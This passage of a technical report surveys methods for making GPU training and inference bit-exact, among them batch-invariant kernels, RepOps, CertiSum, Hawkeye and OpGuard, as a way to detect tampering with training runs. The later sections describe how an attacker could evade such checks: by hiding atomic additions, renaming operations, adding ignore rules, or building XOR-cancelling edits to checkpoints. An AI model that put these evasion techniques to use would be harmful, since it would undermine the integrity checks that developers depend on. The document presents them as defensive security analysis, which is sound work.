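DASH offers two remedies. In the simpler one, every processor handles the queries in reverse order, and those with little else to do can move on early to the next attention head (a layer runs several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values). The other pairs the block of keys that needs the most work with the one that needs the least, the second most with the second least, and so on, and then staggers the starts as in the table.

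A simple model shows what there is to gain. Let n be the number of processors and of blocks, m the number of heads, c the time to compute one contribution and r the time to add it to the total. For causal attention, the times are approximately

FlashAttention-3: mn(c + r) + (n − 1)r

reversed order: m(n + 1)(c + r)/2 + (n − 1)r

paired blocks: m(n + 1)(c + r)/2.

In the model, both remedies take about half as long as the original when there are many heads and processors. In practice, the speedup was at most 1.28-fold. The model ignores the time processors need to signal to one another. The paired schedule also needs more of the GPU's fastest memory, and for larger heads it was slower than reversing the order.

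All of these schedules are repeatable, but they don't all add in the same order, so they can give different bits. A developer who upgraded to a faster deterministic kernel between the original run and the replay could get a mismatch without any tampering.

Some deterministic modes avoid the fast kernels. The Megatron recipe in vLLM's *Reproducibility* has users uninstall FlashAttention-3 first, and Nvidia's TAO toolkit switches to a plain mathematical version of attention. Both approaches are reasonable for an experiment, but a large production run needs something like the ordered FlashAttention-3 or DASH.

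### Batch-invariant kernels

Qiang and colleagues assume that every GPU always processes the same number of equally long sequences. Under that assumption, run-to-run determinism is enough for a replay. Batch invariance becomes necessary when a developer wants to re-run one suspicious example alone, or when training includes text the model generates as it learns.

Thinking Machines showed the effect on generated text by sending a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 the same request 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while 8 said "New York City". An inference server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the order in which the kernels added numbers depended on the batch size.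 With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

A batch-invariant kernel must add the numbers for each token in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This matters mainly for the three operations that contain sums, since operations that treat each number separately rarely cause trouble.

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides each token's numbers by the square root of their average square. If one processor handles each token, the order of addition is the same for 200 tokens as for 2,000. But when there are fewer tokens than processors, a fast kernel avoids leaving processors idle by splitting each token's sum among several processors, which changes the order. The simplest solution is to leave the extra processors idle, since small batches finish quickly anyway. Another is to use the same split for every batch size.

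**Matrix multiplication.** Fast kernels divide the output into tiles and assign each tile to one processor. For small batches, they may also split each sum across processors (*split-K*) or switch to hardware instructions that can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines used one configuration for every size. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS is not batch-invariant. It also gave up split-K in most cases.

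**Attention.** When the model generates text, it has only one new query at a time but may have thousands of keys, so splitting the keys among processors is hard to avoid. The usual method sets the number of parts based on how many processors are free. It might split 1,000 keys into four parts of 250 one time and two parts of 500 the next. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 keys are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

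Stored keys cause another problem, because processing them separately from new keys changes the order of addition. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 keys already in memory and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the stored keys and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 keys together takes four. Thinking Machines therefore stores the new keys with the old ones before the attention kernel starts.

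DeepSeek uses two attention kernels for generation. The first gives each sequence to a single processor. The second splits each of the last few sequences across several processors to finish them faster, but adds numbers in the same order as the first.

To test for batch invariance, a developer can run one input alone, then in batches of many sizes and at different positions within them, and compare the bits each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results with ordinary kernels in vLLM, a widely used inference engine, so a kernel that isn't batch-invariant could pass a test that tried only two sizes.

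Several projects have built on this work for reinforcement learning, in which one program, the sampler, generates text and another, the trainer, updates the model. LMSYS added batch-invariant operations to the inference engine SGLang (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a bit-for-bit match between vLLM as the sampler and TorchTitan as the trainer while fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of match on Google's TPUs.

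Exact agreement between the sampler and the trainer was meant to make training more stable, but it could also help detect tampering. Both programs compute the probability of every generated token, so once their results normally match exactly, any difference needs an explanation. The comparison runs throughout training and takes little extra computation, though it can't reveal an alteration in a kernel that both programs use.

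### Exact replay in practice

As early as 2022, Google built the training system for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, so that restarting from any checkpoint would reproduce the following steps bit for bit. The system combined a deterministic JAX and XLA stack with a data pipeline in which the contents of each batch depended only on the step number.

DeepSeek went further by aiming for the same bits in pre-training, later training and inference. It also designed its kernel compiler settings so that developers can validate new kernels by matching them exactly to hand-written versions. ByteDance appears to use deterministic attention on thousands of GPUs, based on internal experience that Qiang and colleagues mention. These companies wanted to find bugs, explain sudden jumps in the loss and stabilise training, but developers can use the same methods to check for tampering.

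An exact replay on the same stack can expose an altered machine that the replay does not use, or malicious code that was active only in the production run, even if the effect on the numbers was tiny. It can also show that someone swapped a batch or edited a checkpoint after the production run recorded its fingerprints. It will not detect an alteration that behaves the same way in both runs.

An attacker could try to get developers to accept small differences between replays again by hiding an atomic addition in a new kernel. A single one could make even honest replays differ slightly, and a developer might put this down to ordinary GPU behaviour. It is therefore worth repeating a few steps regularly during the production run and treating any loss of determinism as a fault to trace.

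AMD notes that exact repetition generally requires the same library versions, the same number of GPUs and the same division of work among them. The developer therefore has to keep the complete software image, and access to enough GPUs of the same model, for as long as it might need to replay the run. Checking a single GPU's share of a step is easier, provided the production run saved that GPU's inputs and a fingerprint of its gradient before combining that gradient with the others. But replaying a whole step from a run on 1,024 machines would normally take 1,024 machines.

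## Getting the same bits across frameworks, GPU layouts and vendors

Fixing the order of addition makes one stack's results repeatable, but a second stack may still produce different bits because it rounds at different points, treats very small numbers differently, or approximates functions such as the exponential differently. Some projects deal with this by specifying every operation, including each rounding step. Others compute sums exactly, so the order doesn't matter. Another approach leaves the production stack unchanged and reproduces its arithmetic on another machine.

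### Why the same order can give different bits

Sums of products are computed mostly in steps of the form a × b + c. Some instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while a *fused multiply-add* rounds only once, at the end. The results can differ, as with 1.0625 × 1.0625 − 1.125 in BF16. The exact product, 1.12890625, is halfway between two BF16 numbers and rounds to 1.125, so subtracting 1.125 gives 0. The fused version subtracts 1.125 from the exact product and gives 0.00390625. Donaghy and colleagues explain that compilers fuse these steps where they can, and that which steps they fuse varies with the hardware.

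Division causes a similar problem. To average gradients, a CPU divides the total and rounds correctly, but an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a reciprocal calculated in advance. In BF16, 5 ÷ 3 rounds to 1.6640625. The reciprocal of 3 rounds to 0.333984375, and multiplying that by 5 gives 1.671875 after rounding. The two methods agree when the divisor is a power of two, so a test on eight machines would not reveal the difference. It does appear on six machines, the number used to train OPEN-1B.

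*Subnormals* are the numbers closest to zero, below about 10⁻³⁸ in FP32 and BF16. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default. The results of functions such as exp and tanh also vary between platforms. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that maths libraries don't have to return the representable number nearest the true value, so two platforms' libraries can disagree in the last bit.

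Even on a single Nvidia GPU, the ordinary generator's random numbers can end up in different places when the GPU divides the work differently. OPEN-1B's counter-based generator avoids this.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a vendor's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may regroup a kernel's additions if its rules class this as safe. Sometimes the driver produces the machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change a kernel's results even if its code stays the same.

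### What happens inside a matrix unit

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. A single instruction multiplies two small tiles of numbers and adds many products at once. No public document specifies exactly how it adds them, so researchers have worked it out by experiment.

In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed the circuits one huge number, its negative, and many copies of a tiny number. A tiny number is lost to rounding if the circuit adds it while the huge number is still in the total, but is kept if the huge pair has already cancelled. So dividing the output by the tiny number shows how many copies were added after the cancellation. Repeating this with the huge pair in different positions reveals the whole order of addition, and similar tests reveal the precision and the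 rounding rule. They then wrote software models and checked each instruction against more than a million sets of random inputs. The ten GPU architectures, eight from Nvidia and two from AMD, needed nine different algorithms.

Two GPU generations from the same vendor can produce different bits. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia's Ampere chips add 16 products in two stages, first the running total and products 1 to 8, then products 9 to 16. The newer Hopper chips add everything in one stage. Suppose the first product is 32,768, the second is −32,768, the ninth is 0.0001 and the rest are zero. By these rules, an Ampere chip cancels the large numbers first and returns 0.0001. A Hopper chip lines up all the products with the largest one, cuts off the digits that don't fit, and returns 0. Reordering instructions in software can't remove this difference, because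 it arises within a single instruction.

Rounding also differs between chips. Xie and colleagues found that AMD's CDNA 3 chips round asymmetrically when they multiply FP16 or BF16 numbers, which can bias the results and so distort a tolerance test based on averages. Nvidia's Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips keep fewer digits in the running total during FP8 multiplications than the newer Blackwell chips do.

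### Prescribing every operation

RepOps, the library behind OPEN-1B, defines one correct result for each operation and makes CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs all return it. It adds numbers in a fixed order and never fuses multiplication with addition. It replaces subnormals with zero everywhere because Apple GPUs do, and it calculates every average by multiplying by the same stored reciprocal. In general, it makes every chip behave like the most limited one.

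Much of OPEN-1B's arithmetic adds without rounding. Its int8 matrix multiplications add whole numbers in a 32-bit integer format, which gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits. The largest product is about 16,000, so overflow would take more than 130,000 terms. The query gradients in attention, which are hard to add repeatably at full speed, are added in 64-bit *fixed point*. This format stores each number as a whole multiple of a small unit, so the order doesn't matter there either.

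OPEN-1B's data loader also must build the same sequence of text windows in every replay. The text comes from four sources, and one random generator picks the source of each document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds combine the run's seed with a fingerprint of the source's name and the number of the current pass through the data.

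The loader joins the chosen documents into one sequence of tokens and cuts it into windows of 4,097, enough for 4,096 inputs and the token that follows each one. To resume from a checkpoint, the loader needs a small record of how many documents it has taken from each source, the pass numbers, the state of the generator that picks sources, and any tokens left over from the last window.

The gradients need a fixed order across the whole cluster. Each of OPEN-1B's 48 GPUs first adds up the gradients from its own small batches. The eight GPUs in a machine then exchange gradients without adding anything, and each GPU adds the eight contributions to its share in numerical order. Finally, the six machines combine their totals as

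((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅).

A single computer can follow the same order by working through the 48 GPUs' shares one at a time. This falls slightly short of layout invariance, because the replay imitates the original layout. Training the same model on four machines would group the gradients differently and could change the bits. Donaghy and colleagues describe the replay as independent of the number of devices, but they report no replay on a different number, as Rhyner and colleagues note.

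*RepDL*, an open-source library from Microsoft, also fixes the order of addition and adds *correct rounding*, which means returning the representable number nearest the exact answer. Once the rule for ties is fixed, only one number qualifies, so two libraries that round correctly must agree even if they calculate the answer in different ways. Rhyner and colleagues list RepDL as evaluated only in FP32.

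A published rule like this is better for detecting tampering than a shared library such as RepOps, because one change to the library's source code could end up in the versions for every chip. Two teams can write separate code to the same rule and still compare every bit.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes ReproFuse, a set of kernels that use the GPU's general-purpose cores instead of its matrix units. These cores follow the public floating-point standard. ReproFuse always fuses multiplication with addition. RepOps makes the opposite choice, but either works if every chip does the same.

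ReproFuse also chooses its kernel settings from the shape of the matrices alone. Automatic tuning picked the same settings on three Nvidia GPU models for only 3 of 9 shapes, and rerunning it on one GPU changed the settings for 1 of the 9. Seven test multiplications gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with ReproFuse, but none did with an earlier method that calls cuBLAS in FP32. Whenever two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the elements differed.

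In the same study, some outputs differed between GPUs because of the date rather than the hardware. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight received different inputs. As a result, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different answers on different GPUs when the answers would otherwise have matched.

### Two frameworks and several layouts

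The vLLM and TorchTitan teams made their programs produce matching results on Qwen3 1.7B by checking every kernel call in the forward pass. Where vLLM used a *fused* kernel, which does several operations at once, they imported that kernel into TorchTitan and wrote a backward pass for it. The measured difference between the two programs' probabilities was exactly zero throughout reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems.

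This agreement is less useful as a tamper check than it sounds, because the two programs now share most of the kernels that a comparison should test. vLLM also has no backward pass to compare with TorchTitan's, since it only generates text. The check can still catch differences in the model code, because each program has its own copy. The vLLM team describes the separate copies as a weakness, because a small edit to either one would break the match. It plans to have both programs share one copy, which would make maintenance easier but weaken the comparison.

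Tensor parallelism, which splits one matrix among several GPUs, can also change the result by changing the order of addition. In some layers, each GPU adds up some of the terms in every sum, and the GPUs then combine their subtotals. One GPU would normally add eight terms from left to right, while two GPUs would add the first four and the last four separately, then add the two subtotals. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this.

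Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, always add in pairs:

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)).

One GPU can do all of this, two GPUs can each take one half, or four can each take one pair. The grouping is the same in each case, and the communication between GPUs follows it. Zhang and colleagues call the method Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK).

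Tests of TBIK used four models to answer competition mathematics problems, with up to 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B with ordinary BF16 kernels gave 12 different answers to each problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different answers per problem to 7.87, and adding TBIK reduced it to 1. TBIK also gave identical probabilities in vLLM on four GPUs and in a PyTorch training program that did not split its matrices.

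A developer could use TBIK to check a layer from a large cluster on a single GPU, if the layer fits. TBIK still relies on the GPU's matrix units, so it doesn't guarantee the same bits on different chips. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two GPU models, but compared layouts only within each model. They left compressed number formats for later work.

### Making the sums exact

The order of additions can't affect the total if none of them needs rounding. Rhyner and colleagues observed that ordinary hardware already adds most MXFP4 products exactly, and they built CertiSum on this. Their method identifies the sums that are guaranteed to be exact and recalculates the rest.

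MXFP4 elements are multiples of 0.5 and no larger than 6. Doubling them gives whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two elements is a whole number no larger than 144 in a suitably small unit. FP32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. If aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers in the two rows, the test is therefore

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴.

If the absolute values of the products add up to less than this limit, every partial sum also stays below it in magnitude, whatever the order of addition, so none is rounded. A small final total doesn't guarantee this, because a partial sum can exceed the limit and be rounded before products of the opposite sign cancel it.

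Take two rows of 4,096 elements in which every block has the same scale. The largest possible sum is

4,096 × 144 = 589,824,

less than 4% of the limit, so FP32 gives the exact answer in any order.

Unequal scales use up the margin. CertiSum measures each row in units based on its smallest scale, so a block with a scale 1,024 times as large contains whole numbers 1,024 times as large. If one row has a single such block of 32 elements, the largest possible sum is

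32 × 144 × 1,024 + 4,064 × 144 = 5,303,808,

which still passes. If the other row has an equally large scale in the same position, that block alone could contribute more than 4.8 billion. The sum may still pass, because the actual elements are usually smaller than 12, but CertiSum has to look at them to find out.

Adding up the absolute products for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum avoids this in most cases through the following steps:

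1. While converting the numbers to MXFP4, it records three values for each row: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q).
2. It decides from the matrix shape and earlier results whether to try the vendor's fast multiplication or go straight to an exact one.
3. If it uses the fast multiplication, it checks each output with the *row bound*, the smallest of L_a × M_b, M_a × L_b and √(Q_a × Q_b). None of these can be less than the sum of the absolute products, so the output is exact if the row bound is below 2²⁴.
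4. If the row bound is too high, it tries tighter and more expensive bounds. One applies the same formulas to each block of 32 elements. Another repeats the multiplication with every sign made positive.
5. It recalculates any output that still fails, using shorter sums, 64-bit floating point or, as a last resort, whole numbers of up to 576 bits.
6. It combines partial sums from different GPUs without rounding them, then rounds the total once.

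For example, the absolute products of the rows (12, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 12, 2) add up to 19. The three formulas give 180, 216 and about 153, and the row bound is the smallest of these, about 153. This is a large overestimate, but it takes only a few operations however long the rows are.

Step 6 matters because rounding too early can make the total wrong. Suppose one GPU has a partial sum of 2²⁴ + 1 and another has −2²⁴. The exact total is 1. If the first GPU rounds its partial sum to FP32 before sending it, it sends 2²⁴ and the total is 0.

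Splitting the work can also change the numbers themselves, because the elements in a block share a scale. CertiSum therefore sets block boundaries by position in the whole tensor and divides work among GPUs only at those boundaries. In attention, the usual fast method rescales its totals whenever a higher score appears, which makes the result depend on the order of the keys. CertiSum instead fixes the reference point for scaling in advance, and keeps the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights exact until a single division at the end.

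In a test on educational web pages, 99.2% of the matrix outputs needed no more than the 24 bits that FP32 provides. But CertiSum runs attention and nearly all the weight-gradient multiplications directly on its exact kernels. Those kernels do 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, so the shortcut covers much less than 99.2% of the work.

Operations that aren't sums must also be computed in a prescribed way. Both vendors' chips use the same lookup tables for the activation function and for encoding each token's position, and CertiSum specifies the rounding in the optimizer. The guarantee also assumes that a matrix unit keeps at least 24 significant bits when it aligns products for addition. Rhyner and colleagues say this must be checked for each kernel and platform. Hopper's FP8 instructions would probably fail the check because of their reduced precision.

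### The trial on AMD and Nvidia chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200, starting from the same state with the same batches. They trained on educational web pages and on source code, using one GPU and then four. With CertiSum, the losses matched exactly at every step, and the tensor fingerprints, final parameters and final optimizer state also matched exactly.

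They ran the same comparison with the vendors' ordinary MXFP4 multiplications and BF16 attention. The losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on the web pages and 1.19% on the code, and by as much as 13.34% and 20.10% respectively. For a loss of 2 nats, 0.75% is 0.015 nats, about four times the variation between seeds that Sengupta measured in small models. Sabotage with an effect of that size could easily go undetected in the ordinary comparison, but with CertiSum a single changed bit would be visible.

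This trial used four GPUs but didn't split any sums between them, so a second experiment tested split sums on AMD chips. It changed the layout every 40 steps, switching between one, two and four GPUs and three ways of dividing the work. CertiSum still exactly matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU. A version without the exact sums first differed from the reference at step 41, the first step after a change of layout, and its loss was eventually up to 4.2% away from the reference.

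A certificate can pass even when the answer is wrong, because the row bound uses only the inputs. If an altered kernel returned wrong products, the certificate would still pass, but comparing the two vendors' outputs would reveal the alteration. Exact sums should also help against attacks that amplify rounding differences, because there are none if the two chips return identical bits. Möller and colleagues used such an attack to give a picture different labels on different GPUs.

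### Imitating the production chip

RepOps, TBIK and CertiSum replace the production kernels, so they can't be used to check a run that has already happened on an ordinary stack. Badash and colleagues instead use what they learned about Nvidia's matrix units to simulate them on an ordinary processor and reproduce their results. The production run needs no changes, and the checker needs to know only which GPU the run used. In tests covering three Nvidia architectures and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats, the simulator matched the hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles. Badash and colleagues also report exact matches for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

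Other groups have built simulators independently. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) covers four generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers three generations of AMD chips, and its simulators were checked with 10 million sets of random inputs. Developers could compare the simulators with one another before trusting any of them.

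A simulator copies whatever the chip normally does, including any fault present in all the chips the simulator's makers tested. It would not copy a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger activates, because random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger. If that trigger later occurred in a training run, the chip's output would differ from the normal result computed by the simulator.

To reproduce a full multiplication from a production run, a checker also has to know the order in which the kernel issued its instructions. Nvidia doesn't fully disclose that order for cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues inferred it from experiments and wrote Triton kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

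These kernels give a developer an exact test of a closed library. An altered cuBLAS that made every result 0.1% too large, as in the earlier example, would fail immediately. The test covers only the library, because both kernels use the same driver and chip. Simulating the recovered order on an ordinary processor would remove those shared parts too, but Yang and colleagues did not try this.

Badash and colleagues have not yet put their simulator into a complete model or extended the work to other vendors. Attention and other compound operations need further reverse engineering.

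### Parts of frontier training that remain uncovered

| Work | Largest demonstration | What gave the same bits |
|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues (OPEN-1B) | Full pre-training, 1.6 billion parameters, 48 GPUs | Designed for Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors |
| vLLM | Forward pass in reinforcement learning, 1.7 billion parameters | Two frameworks on one machine |
| Zhang and colleagues (TBIK) | Forward pass, 32 billion parameters | Two to eight GPUs of one model |
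| Cooper and colleagues (ReproFuse) | Linear layers, forward pass | Three Nvidia GPU models |
| Rhyner and colleagues (CertiSum) | 200 training steps, 8 billion parameters | AMD and Nvidia, up to four GPUs |
| Badash and colleagues (Hawkeye) | Single matrix multiplications | Nvidia GPUs and an ordinary processor |

None of this work has shown exact agreement between vendors on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The largest complete run in the table used 48 GPUs, all from Nvidia. A larger cluster mostly adds communication, which CertiSum's exact merging should handle in principle, but it also uses software that a four-GPU test doesn't run.

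The models in the table are also dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters. Many of the largest models instead send each token to only a few experts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tiny numerical difference can then send a token to a different expert, which makes exact agreement both harder and more valuable. DeepSeek made the training of such a model repeat exactly, but only on its own stack. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* includes a demonstration on a frontier model with experts, using whole-number arithmetic throughout, but only for generating text. CertiSum's published tests don't include dividing the experts among GPUs.

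FP8 is not covered either. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to extend to MXFP8, which also gives each block a shared scale. But MXFP8 elements have more digits, so fewer sums would pass the test and more would need to be recalculated exactly. Nvidia's NVFP4 would need new bounds and kernels.

None of these projects covers Google's TPUs either, so none has made JAX on TPUs match PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs bit for bit during training. A developer who wants a reference implementation that independent still has to compare numbers within a tolerance. Exact checks of individual operations can support that comparison, for example by repeating a cuBLAS matrix multiplication in Triton or recalculating a single tile on a CPU.

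## Finding the first operation where two runs differ

Suppose a production run and its replay should match exactly, but their parameters differ after 1,000 steps. By then almost every tensor is different, so comparing the parameters does little to identify the cause. The developer needs to find the earliest operation that had the same inputs in both runs but different outputs. OpGuard, the debugging system from ByteDance and the University of Michigan, automates this search.

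### Choosing the comparison points

Zhou and colleagues compare the inputs and outputs of operations that the model code calls directly, such as a linear layer, a normalisation or an attention block. Any correct implementation has to produce these tensors, however it computes them. Comparing every kernel would produce many meaningless differences, because two stacks that train the same model don't run the same kernels. One may use a single fused kernel where the other uses three. Comparing only whole training steps would be too coarse to show which operation differed first.

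OpGuard finds the comparison points in a short preliminary run. Each stack trains for a few steps while OpGuard records the Python function calls and the GPU's activity. For each operation, it works back through the chain of calls, skips those inside compilers and vendor libraries, and picks the nearest function in the user's own code. It then keeps the points that both stacks share. In eight training set-ups, its points covered at least 95% of the kernels, while points that engineers picked by hand in two set-ups covered 33% and 45%.

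Next, OpGuard removes harmless variation by fixing the seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order of reductions. To compare runs that split their matrices among different numbers of GPUs, it can make every GPU do the full calculation. This keeps the order of addition the same but bypasses the production code for splitting matrices, so the comparison would miss tampering in that code.

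OpGuard deliberately does not change the timing of custom kernels. If a kernel's result depends on which task finishes first, OpGuard treats that as a fault. This should also expose an atomic addition an attacker has hidden in a new kernel to make honest replays differ.

### Matching the two logs

During the full comparison, OpGuard runs a small kernel before and after each chosen operation to compute 32-bit fingerprints of its inputs and outputs, because saving the complete tensors would be far too slow. The fingerprint kernels run in the same GPU queue as the operation, so they read each tensor at the right moment without delaying other queues. Each log entry also records the operation's name, the tensor's shape and number format, the GPU and the time.

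The two logs rarely list the same operations in the same order. In a simplified example from a layer with experts, the second run runs the experts before the normalisation, which is harmless because neither depends on the other. It also fuses the normalisation with a conversion to FP32.

| First run | Second run | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Send tokens to experts | Send tokens to experts | Yes |
| Normalise | | No |
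| Convert to FP32 | | No |
| Run experts | Run experts | Yes |
| | Normalise and convert | No |
| Combine results | Combine results | Yes |

To find such a matching, OpGuard first looks for entries that are easy to identify because nothing nearby has the same name and tensor shape. These anchors divide the logs into short windows. Within a window, let S(u, v) be the best score for matching the first u entries of one log with the first v entries of the other. Then

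S(u, v) = max{ S(u−1, v−1) + m, S(u−1, v) − g, S(u, v−1) − g }.

Here m is the reward for matching entries u and v, and g is the penalty for leaving an entry out. Two entries can match only if they have the same name, shape, format and GPU number. OpGuard calculates S only where u and v are close together, because most reordering is local. It then makes a last pass to find matches that fell just across a window's edge.

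OpGuard then compares the fingerprints in each matched pair, in order. The pairs before the first mismatch form the *longest identical prefix*. OpGuard confirms a suspected mismatch by comparing the full tensors byte by byte, then reports the operation, its place in the source code and the operations around it.

In a test on nine pairs of logs, the matching led to the expected operation every time, even though 7.4% of the entries in one pair had no match. An attacker could rename an operation so that it has no match and is left out of the comparison. But if the operation's output affects the model, that output has to reach a later operation that does have a match, so the mismatch would only appear slightly later.

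### The race in the embedding kernel

The PyTorch race condition that cost ByteDance's engineers five days shows how this works. It was in the backward pass of the *embedding table*, which holds a row of numbers for each token. The error developed as follows:

1. The forward pass of step 3,080 was normal, and the loss exactly matched that of a correct run.
2. In the backward pass of the same step, the race corrupted a few gradients on one GPU.
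3. The optimizer used these gradients to update that GPU's part of the table.
4. The forward pass of step 3,081 read the wrong rows, which changed the loss by about 0.00001.
5. The error spread to other GPUs and later layers. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most GPUs had wrong tensors.

In the original investigation, engineers repeated the run, changed settings and swapped kernels, but the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. They concentrated on the forward pass, where the symptoms appeared, but the error came from the backward pass of the previous step.

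With OpGuard, the diagnosis took 15 minutes. The version the engineers used didn't cover the backward kernel, so it pointed to the next operation that read the corrupted table. The engineers then added one line of code that intercepted the table's gradient. This made the run repeatable again, which confirmed that the error came from the embedding's backward pass. One more test identified the kernel. OpGuard now covers backward kernels and should report this one directly.

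The two times aren't quite comparable. The five days run from the first report to when the cause was found, while the 15 minutes are the engineers' rough estimate of how long they spent examining OpGuard's results. The 15 minutes don't include the training runs that produced those results.

### Results on 20 production failures

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard when simpler methods failed, and Zhou and colleagues report all 20 of these cases. Each time, the first difference was inside the faulty kernel or in the first operation that used its output. In the 11 cases with reliable times, the median diagnosis time fell from 4 days to 5 minutes, although these times were measured in the same uneven way.

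Nine of the 20 comparisons used the same stack twice, which can't reveal tampering that behaves the same way every time. The other 11 are closer to a tamper check. Five changed one setting, two used an earlier stable version, and four used another stack with more than 10,000 lines of different code.

Zhou and colleagues also tested TTrace, Jiang and colleagues' tool for comparing tensors within a tolerance, on the same 20 failures. It flagged 11. On average, it narrowed the cause to about 7 modules containing 46 kernels, whereas OpGuard identified one operation. TTrace missed very small errors because it accepts any difference within the expected rounding error. It also missed intermittent races, and saving full tensors changed the timing enough to make some races harder to reproduce.

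The test put TTrace at a disadvantage because most of the cases lacked a single-GPU reference and the researchers had to supply a substitute. TTrace also remains useful where two stacks can't produce the same bits even without tampering, whereas OpGuard would report a difference almost immediately.

To see which parts of OpGuard mattered, Zhou and colleagues changed one part at a time and counted how often the changed version identified exactly the same operation as the full version.

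| Change | Exact location |
|---|---|
| Only 40 hand-picked comparison points | 2 of 20 |
| Tolerance of 0.001 instead of determinism controls | 7 of 20 |
| Tolerance of 0.00001 instead of determinism controls | 10 of 20 |
| Sum of the entries as the fingerprint | 14 of 20 |
| GPU finishes all its work at each point | 16 of 20 |

The looser tolerance did worse than the tighter one, probably because a small error stayed within it until later operations made the error bigger. Rounding can hide a change of one bit or one token in a sum. Making the GPU finish its work at every point changed the timing so much that four bugs could no longer be reproduced. The table measures how precisely OpGuard located a fault, so OpGuard may still have found a difference where the table shows a miss.

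When engineers first use OpGuard on a new model or type of chip, they typically see 2 to 10 harmless differences, for example in unused padding. They dismiss each one in a few minutes and add a one-line rule to ignore it. For tamper checks, someone should review these rules carefully, because an attacker who can add a rule can hide a real mismatch.

OpGuard also located 8 of 10 bugs in open-source software. In one of the other two, a library prepared the input's position numbers incorrectly, so the first operation OpGuard could compare already had the wrong input. A tampered data loader could have the same effect.

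### Why XOR is not enough against an attacker

OpGuard's fingerprint uses *XOR*, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It divides the tensor into 32-bit words and combines them all:

F = w₁ ⊕ w₂ ⊕ … ⊕ w_N.

Flipping any single bit of the tensor changes F, and a random corruption goes unnoticed with a probability of 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. But F doesn't depend on the order of the words, so swapping two rows leaves it unchanged, as does flipping the same bit in two different words. Zhou and colleagues accept these limitations because accidental errors rarely cancel, although they did once in a model with two identical embedding tables.

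An attacker can make errors cancel on purpose. Suppose the attacker has 33 possible small changes, each to a different word, and each change flips some pattern of the 32 bits in F. Any 33 such patterns include a group that cancels out, and simple linear algebra finds it almost instantly. If the attacker makes only the changes in that group, F stays the same. A tensor with millions of entries gives the attacker a huge number of such groups to choose from.

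Altering a tensor inside a training step without changing its fingerprint usually isn't enough to avoid detection, because later untampered operations would turn it into outputs with different fingerprints. Editing a saved checkpoint is more dangerous, because the edited file still matches the log if the attacker preserves its XOR fingerprint. A developer who replays the next step then loads the edited parameters into both stacks and gets matching results.

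A *cryptographic hash*, such as SHA-256, prevents this. It also turns a large file into a short value, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. However, hashing large amounts of data is slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking the work of untrusted computers, took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip to hash the complete state of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 96 gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing 100 gigabytes takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. Either time is acceptable for an occasional checkpoint, but hashing every tensor in every step would take too long.

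It therefore makes sense to use XOR for the search and cryptographic hashes for checkpoints and batches. Once the search has narrowed to a single suspicious step, it becomes practical to hash every tensor in that step cryptographically.

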